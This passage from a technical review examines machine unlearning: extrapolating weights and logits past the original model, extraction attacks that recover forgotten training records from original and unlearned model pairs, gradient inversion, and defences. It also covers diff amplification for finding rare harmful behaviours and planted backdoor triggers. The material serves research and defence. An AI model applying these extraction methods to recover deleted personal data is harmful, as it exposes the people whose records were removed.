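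*ForgetMe* (2025) reports similar measurements for image models, with unlearning adapters applied at different strengths. Its score combines forgetting the target with preserving the rest of the picture. For cats the score was 0.16 at a tenth of full strength, 0.15 at half strength and 0.91 at full strength. For birds it was 0.10, 0.26 and 0.72. Most of the effect came between half and full strength, so a parabola would predict little or no gain from moving the weights past the original. On ImageNet the score fell from 0.57 at a tenth of full strength to 0.15 at seven-tenths, then rose to 0.58 at full strength, so a stronger adapter didn't always have a stronger effect.

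### When weights and logits extrapolate alike

For each possible next token, a language model computes a number called a logit, and it converts the logits into probabilities. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, analyse a simplified model whose logits f are linear in the weights. A change in the weights then changes the logits by J times that change, where J is a fixed matrix of derivatives. On the line through the original and unlearned models,

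f(θ₀ + αΔ) = f(θ₀) + αJΔ.

Setting α = 1 shows that JΔ is the difference between the two models' logits, so

f(θ₀ + αΔ) = f(θ₀) + α[f(θᵤ) − f(θ₀)].

Extrapolating the weights and extrapolating the logits therefore give identical outputs. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, and the original model's logit for the correct one is 2 higher than for the wrong one, giving the correct one a probability of 88%. In the unlearned model, the correct one's logit is 1 lower than the wrong one's, and its probability is 27%. Unlearning reduced the gap by 3, so moving to α = −1 adds 3 to the original gap, making it 5 and the probability 99%. Someone who could read both models' logits could do the same without changing the weights, though *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that the gain from working with outputs shrinks as the original memorises more.

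Real models are only roughly linear, and Luong and Chen measured how close the approximation is. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the TOFU authors and wanted to estimate what it would predict if it had never seen some of them. They moved its weights halfway back to their pre-fine-tuning values, trained briefly on the retain set, and doubled the resulting change in log-probabilities. This linear estimate put the drop specific to the forget set at 1.9 nats per token, about four-fifths of the true gap of 2.45 (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability).

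However, the same operation also raised the probability of correct answers about authors the model had never seen, by 0.96 nats. The first extrapolation was also the least reliable. Doubling its strength raised the average drop from 0.62 to 2.47 nats, so Luong and Chen don't extrapolate in the first round, and they measure the direction again after each round. They were also aiming at a model that training can produce, whereas nobody has trained the model that lies past the original.

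### The mirror-image experiment

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, looked for a way to unlearn without gradient ascent, which often ruins a model's general abilities. They train the original further on the forget set, with a second loss term that holds its predictions on the retain set in place. From this memorisation model, θₘ, they go back through the original and out the other side:

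θᵤ = θ₀ − s(θₘ − θ₀),

where s is the strength of the extrapolation. Their results on the MUSE news test, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, were as follows.

| Model | Reciting the forget set | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| s = 0.5 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 56.2 |
| s = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| s = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
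| s = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| s = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |

The first half-step lowered recitation by 22 points without affecting the retain set, so the direction was specific to the forget set and recitation changed steeply near the original weights. If that slope continued on the other side, half a step towards the memorisation model would raise recitation from 58 to about 80. The results tables don't include the memorisation model's scores, which would show whether the slope continues. If a developer used this method at its default strength of 4 and published both the original and unlearned models, the memorisation model θₘ would lie at α = −¼ on the line through them.

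Huang and colleagues also compared the memorisation update with an NPO update from the same original model, and found that the two pointed in almost opposite directions. Two unrelated updates to billions of weights would be nearly perpendicular, so reversing the NPO update probably moves the weights in roughly the same direction as memorisation training. The comparison doesn't show how far the weights could move in that direction before the model stopped improving.

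There is reason to be cautious about these numbers. At s = 1 the formula is ordinary task-vector subtraction, yet the task-vector baseline in the same results table hardly lowered recitation and scored 66.2 on forget-set questions, slightly above the original. The two methods differ only in the retain-set term and the training settings, and a gap of 30 points or more is large for those differences to explain. It would help if another group repeated the experiment.

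The baseline result is also evidence against the first-order argument. The task vector came from a copy fine-tuned to memorise the articles, but subtracting it from the original had almost no effect. If a weight change can have a strong effect when added and hardly any when subtracted, reversing an unlearning update may add little knowledge even if the update removes it well.

### Raising a capability is harder than lowering it

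Most changes to a trained model's weights make it worse, so it is not very surprising that extrapolation can lower a skill. In the image experiments in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, too, training raised accuracy on the target tasks and subtraction lowered it. Training had already produced the better model in these cases, but amplification would require extrapolation to produce the better model.

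Moving weights past those of the trained model has strengthened the effect of alignment training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used twelve open models whose developers had also published the checkpoint from before alignment training. They moved each model's weights 10 to 50% further along the line from that checkpoint, choosing the distance with a separate set of prompts and an automatic scorer. With no further training, all twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Their win rates, corrected for answer length, rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points.

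In a controlled experiment, copies of one model were aligned on different amounts of data. Extrapolation raised the win rate of the copy trained on all the data from 17.3% to 20.2%, and that of the copy trained on a fifth of it from 12.9% to 21.3%. The copy trained on 40% gained only 2 points. Training for longer or with a higher learning rate also reduced the gains. So extrapolation worked best when training had stopped well short of what was possible. For amplification, the corresponding case is an original model that has only partly learned the forget set.

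Zheng and colleagues also found pairs of models for which extrapolation failed. Extrapolating from a pre-trained model past its instruction-tuned version produced a worse model. Extrapolating between two separately trained models gave no improvement, even when they shared a base. Exact unlearning may have the same problem, because the retrained model also comes from a separate training run.

All of these extrapolations continue in the direction that training had taken. Strengthening removed knowledge would instead mean moving the original weights in the opposite direction to the unlearning update. *Neon* (2025) uses a similar method for image generators. It briefly fine-tunes a generator on its own images, which makes it worse, then moves the original weights the opposite way, producing a better generator than the original. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the improvement was similar to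 that from fine-tuning on four times as much real data. The paper's explanation is that training on synthetic data and training on more real data move the weights in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues' comparison of directions suggests something similar for forgetting and memorising, but *Neon* improves overall image quality, whereas recalling one person's address is a much narrower task.

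Adapters for image models can also work in reverse. *Concept Sliders* (2023) trains an adapter to strengthen one attribute of a picture and weaken another, and applying it with a negative scale does the opposite. But its training objective includes both attributes, so in a sense it trains both directions. Most unlearning objectives don't specify what should happen when the weights move past the original.

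The table uses one scale for all these experiments, where 0 is the model before the training run and 1 is the model after it.

| Update | What training did | Where extrapolation went | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (Zheng and colleagues) | Raised preference scores | 1.1 to 1.5 | Scores rose further |
| Memorisation (Huang and colleagues) | Increased memorisation of the forget set | −0.5 to −8 | Forget-set scores fell |
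| Task vectors (*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*) | Improved image tasks | Below 0 | Accuracy fell |
| Self-training (*Neon*) | Worsened pictures | Below 0 | Pictures improved |
| Unlearning | Lowers forget-set scores | Below 0 | No known test in a language model |

### Weight edits that scale what is already there

Weight steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its weights along a chosen direction, and some of these edits are simple enough to work out exactly. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes an edit that removes a direction d, a vector of length 1, from what a layer writes into the model's activations:

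W′ = W − ddᵀW.

If a developer used this edit for unlearning, the update would be −ddᵀW, and at position α the layer's output along d would be 1 − α times its original size. The output along d is zero at α = 1, double at α = −1 and triple at α = −2, so the linear argument holds exactly here, at least for a single layer. But if the original layer's output along d is zero, it stays zero at every α. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* makes the same point, that amplification cannot induce a feature that wasn't there before.

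*AI Engram* (2026) uses a related edit. It estimates each concept's share of a weight matrix from typical inputs for that concept, then subtracts that share multiplied by an adjustable strength. A negative strength would add the share to weights that already contain it. Like a reversed Unmerge update, this would add no new facts. It could still help when a model has learned a fact but rarely produces it because other answers compete with the correct one.

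### How specific is an update to its purpose?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied whether the weight changes from safety training are specific to safety. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and extracted the leading directions of the difference, which account for most of its size. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update along those directions.

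The leading directions made both maths training and harmful training more effective than random directions did, though the differences were modest. On the smallest Llama model, fine-tuning on harmful answers raised harmfulness from 2.80 to 4.07 on a five-point scale. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept three-quarters of the directions, harmfulness reached 3.66 with the leading alignment directions and 3.56 with the directions of a random matrix. In another experiment, they mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the leading alignment directions from the resulting update. Compared with removing random directions, this made maths accuracy fall faster, but harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

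Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive in general to changes along the leading directions. If unlearning updates are similar, going past the original would disturb many abilities at once, and a higher forget-set score might have little to do with the forget set. But −Δ combines the directions with specific signs and proportions, which the set of directions alone does not determine. The steady retain scores in Huang and colleagues' experiment suggest that such a combination can be selective. The study by Ponkshe and colleagues is therefore a stronger argument for careful controls than against amplification.

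Work on removing harmful knowledge has also had trouble with selectivity. Liu and colleagues describe SKU, an unlearning framework built on task-vector subtraction that aims to remove harmful knowledge while preserving performance on normal prompts. They also report that plain subtraction may become unstable when a developer handles several removal requests in sequence.

Attempts to reverse unlearning in a model's activations have had mixed results. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) computes the average direction of the change that unlearning causes and uses it to steer the unlearned model back. At the best steering strength, this recovered a little over half of the lost performance on English questions. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) tested an attack that subtracts the exact vector the developer used to redirect activations, and it failed. The suggested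 reason is that many different activations lead to a refusal but only a few lead to a correct answer, so a small error is enough to prevent a correct answer. Reversing the full weight change avoids that error because it restores the original model exactly, but a small error could matter again if the weights move past the original.

### How extrapolation fails

Unlearning updates usually do some damage to other abilities. *SAGE* (2026) tries to correct the finished update by comparing the unlearned model with the original. By the first-order argument, moving the original's weights in the opposite direction to the update should improve every ability the update harmed. *Neon* found something like this for image generators, but it is implausible for a well-trained language model. Such a model is probably close to a peak of general ability, so moving its weights in either direction would reduce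 that ability.

Near a peak, the loss of general ability grows with the square of the step, while the gain in forget-set knowledge grows in proportion to the step as long as b is positive. Suppose a step of size α adds 10α points on the forget set and removes 20α² points of general ability. A step of 0.1 then adds 1 point and removes 0.2, a step of 0.5 adds 5 and removes 5, and a full step adds 10 and removes 20. In practice, the gain also levels off as steps get larger. Any amplification should therefore be most likely to appear at small steps, where it is also smallest and hardest to tell from noise.

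The distance a model's weights can move before its output becomes incoherent varies a lot. *SACE* (2026) scaled adapters that erase concepts from an image generator and looked for the strongest setting before picture quality collapsed. For one method, the limit was the normal strength for all three concepts tested, while for another it was five times the normal strength for nudity and churches and three times for Van Gogh's style. These tests moved the weights towards more forgetting, so little can be inferred about the exact limit in reverse, though it probably also depends on both the method and the material. Huang and colleagues' models held up to s = 4 but had lost about a tenth of their retain-set score by s = 8.

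Even a straight line between two good models can cross a region of high loss, so researchers sometimes train a curved path between them. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) applies both kinds of path to unlearning. Past the original weights, there is no second good model to serve as the curve's endpoint, so correcting the path would require a training signal, such as part of the forget set.

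Extrapolation also exaggerates habits that a model picked up by accident. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with 40% of the alignment data, a very small extrapolation made answers much longer without a lasting improvement in quality, apparently because the preferred answers in the training data were longer. If an unlearning run taught a model to give short or evasive answers, reversing that update on the original model might make its answers longer. The longer answers would mention more facts, including some from the forget set, which could raise the model's score on a test that only counts correct details, even if its recall had not improved.

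### What a fair test would need

The model whose weights have moved past the original has to be compared with the original model, using the same prompts and number of attempts. A comparison with the unlearned model would count restoring the knowledge as strengthening it. The original model's score also has to leave room for improvement. In Huang and colleagues' TOFU experiment, it was already 0.985 out of 1 for overlap with the correct forget-set answers. An experimenter could train the original for fewer passes over the data about the fictitious authors, or measure how many attempts it takes to get a correct answer.

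A second comparison should move the original in a random direction, changing each layer by the same distance as −Δ does. Ponkshe and colleagues' study is a good example because it has two such controls, one built from a random matrix and one from a random selection of the update's own directions. An unlearning update for a different forget set would be a stricter control. If reversing the update for one group of authors improves recall of another group just as much, the effect isn't specific to the removed data.

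The test also needs two kinds of held-out facts: facts that the model learned but nobody removed, and facts that it never saw. Luong and Chen's weight change made correct answers about unseen authors 2.6 times as probable per token, though those answers can't have come from memory. Without the second kind of fact as a check, a similar rise on the forget set could be mistaken for recovered knowledge. Extrapolation might also just make likely answers even more likely, so the experimenter should run the original model at several sampling temperatures (settings for how random its choices are) and compare the extrapolated model with the best result.

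Finally, the experimenter needs a general-ability score at every position and should choose α on one half of the forget set and report results on the other, because the best of twenty positions will often beat the original by luck. The whole experiment would take little compute on TOFU. A forget-set score above the original's at a small negative α would suggest that the removed knowledge was strengthened, provided that scores don't rise similarly for unseen authors or along the random directions and general ability stays about the same.

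## Do the two models' outputs together reveal more than the original alone?

Researchers have tested extrapolation past the original model on language models' outputs, though apparently not on their weights. In *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) combined an original model's predictions for each next token with those of an unlearned one. This recovered more of the forget set word for word than the original model did alone. NeurIPS lists the paper as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

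The attack needs only each model's next-token probabilities and doesn't change any weights. Anyone who has downloaded both models can compute these probabilities, and a provider might also return them through its API.

### The formula and the filter

Suppose the text so far is the start of a private record. Let p₀ be the original model's probability for some next token, pᵤ the unlearned model's probability, and q the probability under an imaginary model of the forget set alone. Wu and colleagues assume that the original's prediction is a blend of the other two:

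log p₀ = (1 − λ) log pᵤ + λ log q + constant

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of training on the forget set. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for q gives, up to another constant,

log q = log pᵤ + w(log p₀ − log pᵤ), with w = 1/λ.

Setting w = 0 gives the unlearned model, and setting w = 1 gives the original. Because λ is below 1, w is above 1, so the estimate of q lies past the original. The position α is related to w by w = 1 − α. Extrapolating the weights would have the same effect if the logits were linear in the weights.

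The blend is an assumption about how training works. A record that appeared many times in the training data probably has a higher λ than one that appeared once, but the attack uses a single w for every record.

Suppose only two tokens could come next, and the correct one has a probability of 0.4 under the original model and 0.2 under the unlearned one. With w = 2, the formula squares p₀ and divides by pᵤ, which gives 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 for the correct token and 0.36/0.8 = 0.45 for the other. Dividing by their sum, 1.25, makes the correct token's probability 0.64, so it is now the more likely token, which it was not under the original model alone. This result depends on the strength of the guidance. At w = 1.4, the correct token's probability reaches only 0.497, and the wrong token remains slightly more likely.

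Dividing by pᵤ can give very unlikely tokens high scores. Suppose a third token makes no sense here and has a probability of 10⁻⁷ under the original model and 10⁻¹⁴ under the unlearned one. Its score is 10⁻¹⁴/10⁻¹⁴ = 1, which is higher than the correct token's 0.8. The attack therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the original is at least γ times that of the most likely token. With γ = 10⁻⁵ and a top probability of 0.6, the cutoff is 6 × 10⁻⁶, which excludes the nonsense token. Wu and colleagues took this filter from contrastive decoding, an earlier method that generates text using the difference between two models. Values of γ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ generally helped, but much larger ones made the attack worse by removing tokens it would otherwise have chosen.

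### How much more the attack recovered

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and the larger Llama2-7B on several datasets. They picked 10% of each dataset as the forget set, went back to the pre-trained weights, and repeated the fine-tuning on the other 90%. This is exact unlearning with respect to the fine-tuning data.

The attacker knows the first half of each sentence, or the question in TOFU, and tries to produce the rest. Both the attack and the comparison run on the original model use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A text counts as an exact match if every word of the true continuation appears in the output in the right order.

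| Forget set | Model | Unlearned alone | Original alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE news | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Synthetic medical notes | Phi-1.5 | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

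For the medical test, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write notes on 1,000 invented patients, and used 100 of them as the forget set. The attacker might know only a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The attack recovered 21 notes using both models, compared with 14 using the original alone. This scenario is the closest to a real privacy breach, but the improvement is only seven notes.

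Wu and colleagues label the biology test "WMDP", which could mislead readers. The test's sentences come from general biology papers in the WMDP retain corpus, the material that unlearning is supposed to leave intact. The result is therefore not evidence that the attack can recover hazardous knowledge.

Exact match is a demanding measure because one wrong token can make everything after it diverge from the correct text. If the original model gets each token right 95% of the time, it reproduces a 50-token continuation exactly about 8% of the time. If guidance raises the rate per token to 97%, it does so about 22% of the time. The attack can therefore double the number of exact matches by correcting only a few tokens per text, usually ones that the original model ranked a close second.

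The comparison is fair because the original model gets the same prompts and the same number of attempts. Merely making likely tokens likelier can't explain the result, since that wouldn't change which tokens greedy decoding picks. Guessing can't explain much of it either, because the retrained model completed at most 1.3% of the texts from the same openings.

These results have two limitations. Each attack had only one attempt per text, whereas someone with just the original model could sample thousands of continuations and would sometimes hit the right one, though they would still have to recognise it. The news results may also overstate what an attacker could recover, because Wu and colleagues used the values of w that recovered the most text when they varied it on MUSE (2 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B). A real attacker doesn't have the forget set and couldn't choose w this way. The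 TOFU and biology tests used the same values without retuning, so they are better evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

### Why heavy memorisation leaves less to gain

Wu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on the news articles for different numbers of passes and found that the attack's advantage shrank as the original model memorised more. If the original already gives the correct token a probability of 0.95, raising it to 0.999 doesn't change the output. In the formula, more training moves λ towards 1, where the original already predicts much as q would and the best w is close to 1. In their experiments, the best w did fall as the number of passes increased.

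Guidance can also introduce mistakes. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.55 under the original and 0.7 under the unlearned model, perhaps because the two training runs happened to differ. With w = 2, its probability drops to 0.39, and the attack fails where the original alone would have succeeded. An original that recites most of a text correctly has more correct tokens that guidance could make wrong, which is probably another reason why a smaller w works better for it.

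Memorisation doesn't explain all the variation in the table. On the biology papers, Llama2-7B alone recovered slightly less than Phi-1.5, yet guidance added 2.5 percentage points for Llama2-7B and 12.3 for Phi-1.5. Setting w = 1.4 suited Llama2-7B on the news articles, which it had memorised far better. A higher value might have worked better on the biology papers, but Wu and colleagues varied w only on MUSE.

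The size of the forget set made little difference to the results on the news data. This suggests that the attack depends on how well the original model memorised each text, and that removing many texts together doesn't protect any one of them.

### Why approximate unlearning gave smaller gains

Wu and colleagues also unlearned the TOFU forget set from Phi-1.5 with approximate methods. They stopped each run once the unlearned model scored no higher on the forget set than the retrained model. This took one pass. Using the original model alone recovered 7.0% of the answers exactly.

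| Unlearning method | Both models together | Unlearned model's retain-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 12.0% | 0.567 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.3% | 0.240 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 9.0% | 0.516 |
| NPO | 8.0% | 0.282 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 8.0% | 0.293 |

The forget set has 400 questions, so gradient ascent gave the attacker about one extra answer, NPO about four and exact retraining about twenty.

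The retain-set scores suggest why. The formula amplifies every difference between the two models' predictions. A retrained model is still a good language model, so its predictions on a forgotten text differ from the original's mainly because it wasn't trained on that text. Gradient ascent also damages the model's general ability, and the formula amplifies that damage too. The approximate method that best preserved the retain-set score also helped the attacker most, so by this measure, more careful unlearning makes the pair of models more revealing.

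The comparison between exact and approximate methods isn't quite even, though, because Wu and colleagues set w to 1.2 for all the approximate methods and to 2 for exact retraining. In the two-token example, w = 1.2 raises the correct token's probability only from 0.40 to 0.45, so weaker guidance may account for part of the gap.

The strong result for exact retraining is surprising, because extrapolating the weights would magnify the random difference between two training runs. Much of that difference seems to cancel in the outputs, because models with quite different weights can make nearly the same predictions. Wu and colleagues' two models also started from the same pre-trained weights and trained only briefly, so they were probably closer to each other than two models trained from scratch. Someone with both models may therefore be able to recover more than the original produces, even if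 extrapolating the weights is unlikely to work after exact retraining.

### The same formula as a safety test

Developers can use the formula to look for problems before releasing a model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to find behaviours that a training run caused but that appear too rarely for ordinary testing. It compares the logits from before and after the run and samples each token from

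logits after + a(logits after − logits before),

where a is a positive number. If the original model takes the place of "after" and the unlearned model the place of "before", this is Wu and colleagues' formula with a = w − 1.

In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Setting a = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. Another experiment used a model with a planted trigger that makes it repeat a hateful sentence. When the trigger was absent, the model mentioned the sentence once in 5,000 answers, and setting a = 1 raised this to once in 50, still without the trigger. A tester could therefore discover the planted behaviour without knowing the trigger.

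A third experiment shows that amplified outputs can overstate what a model has learned. Goodfire compared checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run on one harmful request. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before the run and complied once in 100 attempts at the end. After 5% of the run, it still refused every time, but amplification with a = 20 made it comply once in 25 attempts, four times the rate of the fully trained model. Goodfire therefore recommends the method for detecting behaviours, not for measuring how common they are.

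Goodfire's increases of up to several hundredfold are much larger than Wu and colleagues' doubling, but the tasks differ. Thousands of different answers can count as harmful, while a private record has only one correct wording. Amplification can make a type of answer more likely without making any particular sentence likely.

Exaggeration also matters for privacy. Amplifying a model that has partly learned a patient's record might produce a fluent note with the wrong diagnosis. Unlike researchers, an attacker can't check the output against the forget set, and a false record could still harm the patient if people believed it.

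Differences between the two models' outputs might help an attacker find out what a developer removed. *Diff Mining* compares the logits of a base model and a fine-tuned one across a general collection of text and gathers the tokens that fine-tuning made more or less likely. Those tokens indicate what the fine-tuning was about, even when the text is unrelated to it. In models with planted biases, the method identified more than a third of the biases without targeted questions. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so a similar comparison might reveal the subject of a forget set, although the experiments did not test unlearning.

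### Recovering text without knowing how it starts

Wu and colleagues' attacker has to know how each record begins. That is realistic for medical notes in a standard format, but less so for a private letter. An attacker may also be able to recover some of these openings. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* reports an attack that uses only the unlearned model's text output and a list of retained prompts. The attack looks for names that trigger unusual refusals, and it reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten prompts.

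*TRACE* (2026) presents an attack on approximate unlearning that doesn't need the opening words of the forgotten text. It first compares each token's embedding, the row of numbers the model stores for that token, before and after unlearning. Unlearning changes the embeddings of the tokens it processes, so the comparison gives a shortlist of tokens the forgotten text may have contained.

The search then builds texts from the shortlist one token at a time, starting with capitalised words and opening punctuation. It ranks partial texts by

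(PPLᵤ − PPL₀) / PPL₀ᴬ,

where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, and the exponent A grows with the length of the text. The numerator favours texts that unlearning made less likely, and the denominator penalises gibberish. With A = 2, a forgotten sentence with a perplexity of 5 under the original and 20 under the unlearned model scores 15/25 = 0.6. An ordinary sentence whose perplexity only rose from 5 to 6 scores 0.04. Gibberish that went from 1,000 to 5,000 scores 0.004, despite having by far the largest difference.

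Such a search tends to produce many versions of the same sentence, so the attack first keeps a wide range of openings and groups similar ones together. It then completes them with a narrower search, skipping openings that an earlier result already covers.

On news sentences, with eight texts removed from Llama2-13B by gradient ascent, the attack recovered 92.5% of them exactly. A version that ranked texts by the original's perplexity alone recovered 35.0%. That version still used the shortlist, which comes from comparing the two models, so it doesn't test the original model by itself. The gap therefore measures only what the unlearned model's predictions add beyond the shortlist, and understates the value of having both models. With 128 texts removed from Llama2-7B by NPO, the attack still recovered 74%.

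These high percentages measure only the share of forgotten texts that appear somewhere among the attack's results, not how many of the results are false. The attack searched for about one and a half times as many distinct texts as the experimenters had removed, so some false ones were likely, and an attacker would have to tell them apart from the real ones. The "WMDP" test in *TRACE* used general biology text from the retain corpus, so it doesn't show that the attack recovers hazardous material.

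In that biology test, the attack was given none of the text, yet it recovered much more of each 512-token passage than Wu and colleagues' method did from the first ten words. On Llama2-7B, its word-overlap score was more than twice as high. But all six unlearning methods in the comparison were approximate, and Wu and colleagues' method gains least from approximate unlearning. Their method also follows only one candidate text, while the newer attack compares many at each step and takes far more computation.

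Exact retraining greatly reduced the success of the search in *TRACE*, which still recovered a small fraction of the texts exactly, but it gave Wu and colleagues' method its largest gains. The likely reason is that the two methods depend on different things. The search has no starting point, so it needs forgotten texts to stand out from all others, and approximate unlearning makes them stand out by pushing their perplexity unusually high. Retraining also changes the embeddings of retained tokens, so the shortlist should be much less useful. Wu and colleagues' method already has the start of a record and only has to choose between plausible next words, so an unlearned model that still predicts text well is more useful to it.

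More memorisation helped the search. With NPO on the small model TinyLlama, exact recovery rose from 51% after four passes of training on the data to 84% after six. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that the gain shrinks with more memorisation, because they measured the improvement over using the original model alone. A well-memorised record is easier to extract overall, even if the second model contributes less.

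### Attacks through an API

*TRACE* also tested the search without access to the weights. The search then had to consider the whole vocabulary at every step, and for TinyLlama after six training passes, exact recovery fell from 84% to 58%. So hiding the weights reduces extraction but doesn't prevent it if a provider offers both versions of a model and returns token probabilities for each.

Providers often withdraw the old version, but Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have saved its logits during an earlier extraction attempt and could later compare them with the new model's. This is harder than having both models because the saved logits cover only the texts that the attacker tried at the time. Once guidance picks a different token, the attacker needs the old model's prediction for a text it never processed. Saved probabilities would be more useful for re-ranking complete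 texts. The attacker could take a thousand continuations that the old model produced, get their probabilities from the new model and look for the ones that had become much less likely.

### Attempts to defend the pair of models

Wu and colleagues tried two defences, both on the MUSE news data with Phi-1.5. In the first, the developer adds unrelated text to the retraining data so that the difference between the models no longer reflects only the forget set. The added text, on subjects such as law, economics and physics, was up to ten times the size of the forget set. This more than doubled the resources needed for retraining, but extraction fell only slightly and stayed well above extraction from the original model alone. The attack compares the models' predictions on one record at a time, and training on economics text presumably does little to change a model's predictions partway through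 a news article.

In the second defence, the developer adds random noise to each gradient step during retraining. At noise levels above 0.4, the attack did little better than an attack on the original model alone. But at those levels the retrained model scored barely higher on the retain set than the pre-trained model, so the noise had removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

Even a perfect defence of this kind would only remove the attacker's gain over the original model alone.

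Adding noise seemed to have a somewhat smaller downside as a defense against the search in *TRACE*. In a test with TinyLlama and gradient ascent, the strongest noise cut the attack's word-overlap score from 0.88 to 0.41. It also weakened the unlearning somewhat, lowering the forgotten text's perplexity under the unlearned model from 20.2 to 16.3. The noise works mainly by changing the embeddings of tokens that weren't in the forget set, so that only about 6% of the tokens on the shortlist came from the forgotten text. This would offer less protection against Wu and colleagues' method, which doesn't use a shortlist.

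Other changes to the unlearned model reduced recovery less. Fine-tuning it on up to 500 retained texts only partly reduced recovery. Dropping the smallest 99% of the values in each gradient step left the attack's word-overlap score at 0.82, even though the unlearning itself had largely failed, with the perplexity of the forgotten text at only 2.3. Compressing the finished model's weights to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, left exact recovery from Llama2-7B unchanged at 95%.

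## Can deleted examples be reconstructed from the update?

A model can recover a capability, such as answering questions about virology, by learning from different documents than the ones deleted. Recovering a record means obtaining the deleted photograph or patient note itself, even if no model can produce it. For example, a regression that predicts income from age and working hours outputs only an income. But its weights depend on the age and hours of everyone in the training data, and the unlearning update can reveal both for a person whose record the developer deleted.

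### One record deleted from a linear model

Bertran and colleagues work this out for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Write x for the deleted person's features, with a final entry that is always 1 to represent the model's constant term. The matrix C describes how the features vary together in the training data. Comparing the equations for the best-fitting model before and after deletion gives

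CΔ = −e·x,

where e is the unlearned model's error in predicting this person's income. Every entry of CΔ is one of the person's features multiplied by the same number, and the last entry is that number. Suppose CΔ is (−92, −80, −2). Dividing by −2 gives (46, 40, 1), so the person was 46 and worked 40 hours a week. Their income was 2 above the unlearned model's prediction. The mean of five numbers is the same calculation with the constant as the only feature.

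C comes from the private training data, but the attacker can estimate it from public data on similar people. Bertran and colleagues tested this on 2018 census survey data from New York, California and Texas, and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. The models explained only about 30% of the variation in income, so even a model that predicts poorly can reveal deleted records.

If a model computes fixed features of an image and then applies a linear layer, the attacker first recovers the deleted image's features, then searches for an image that has them. With small colour photographs and 4,096 random features, this produced images that resembled the deleted ones, even though the developer had fully retrained the model. For classifiers, the formula is only approximate and the results were less exact. In one case, the attack did about as well as picking the public record whose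 prediction changed most.

### Gradient inversion

A deep network has no such formula, so the attacker has to search. In gradient inversion, the attacker starts with a random input, computes the gradient that training the original model on it would produce, and repeatedly adjusts the input to bring that gradient closer to a target. Researchers developed the method to test federated learning, in which participants train on their own devices and share gradients instead of data. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the difference between an original and an unlearned model as the target.

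The search can work because a gradient contains a lot of information about its input. In a fully connected first layer, for example, the gradient for each weight is one pixel multiplied by an error signal, so the gradient of a single image contains scaled copies of that image. With Δ as the target, the attacker looks for the input x′ that minimises

−cos(gradient of x′, Δ) + c·TV(x′).

The first term rewards gradients that point in the same direction as Δ, whatever their length, so the attacker doesn't need to know the learning rate. TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and c sets how strongly the search penalizes noisy images.

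Hu and colleagues pre-trained image classifiers on 80% of a dataset, fine-tuned them for one pass on the rest, and deleted one image. The objects in the reconstructed images were recognisable when the unlearning method was a single gradient step, but mostly unrecognisable when the developer repeated the fine-tuning without the image. Random differences between the two training runs obscured the image's gradient. Exact unlearning protected the deleted image better than it protected the census records, because linear regression has no such differences.

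Very small training sets were an exception. When the fine-tuning set had only eight images, some reconstructions after exact unlearning were also recognisable. Their average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy; higher is better) was 13.2 decibels, compared with 12.8 after approximate unlearning. For scale, a blank mid-grey picture scores at least 6 decibels against any image, because none of its pixels can be off by more than half the brightness range.

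### Filtering out the retain gradient

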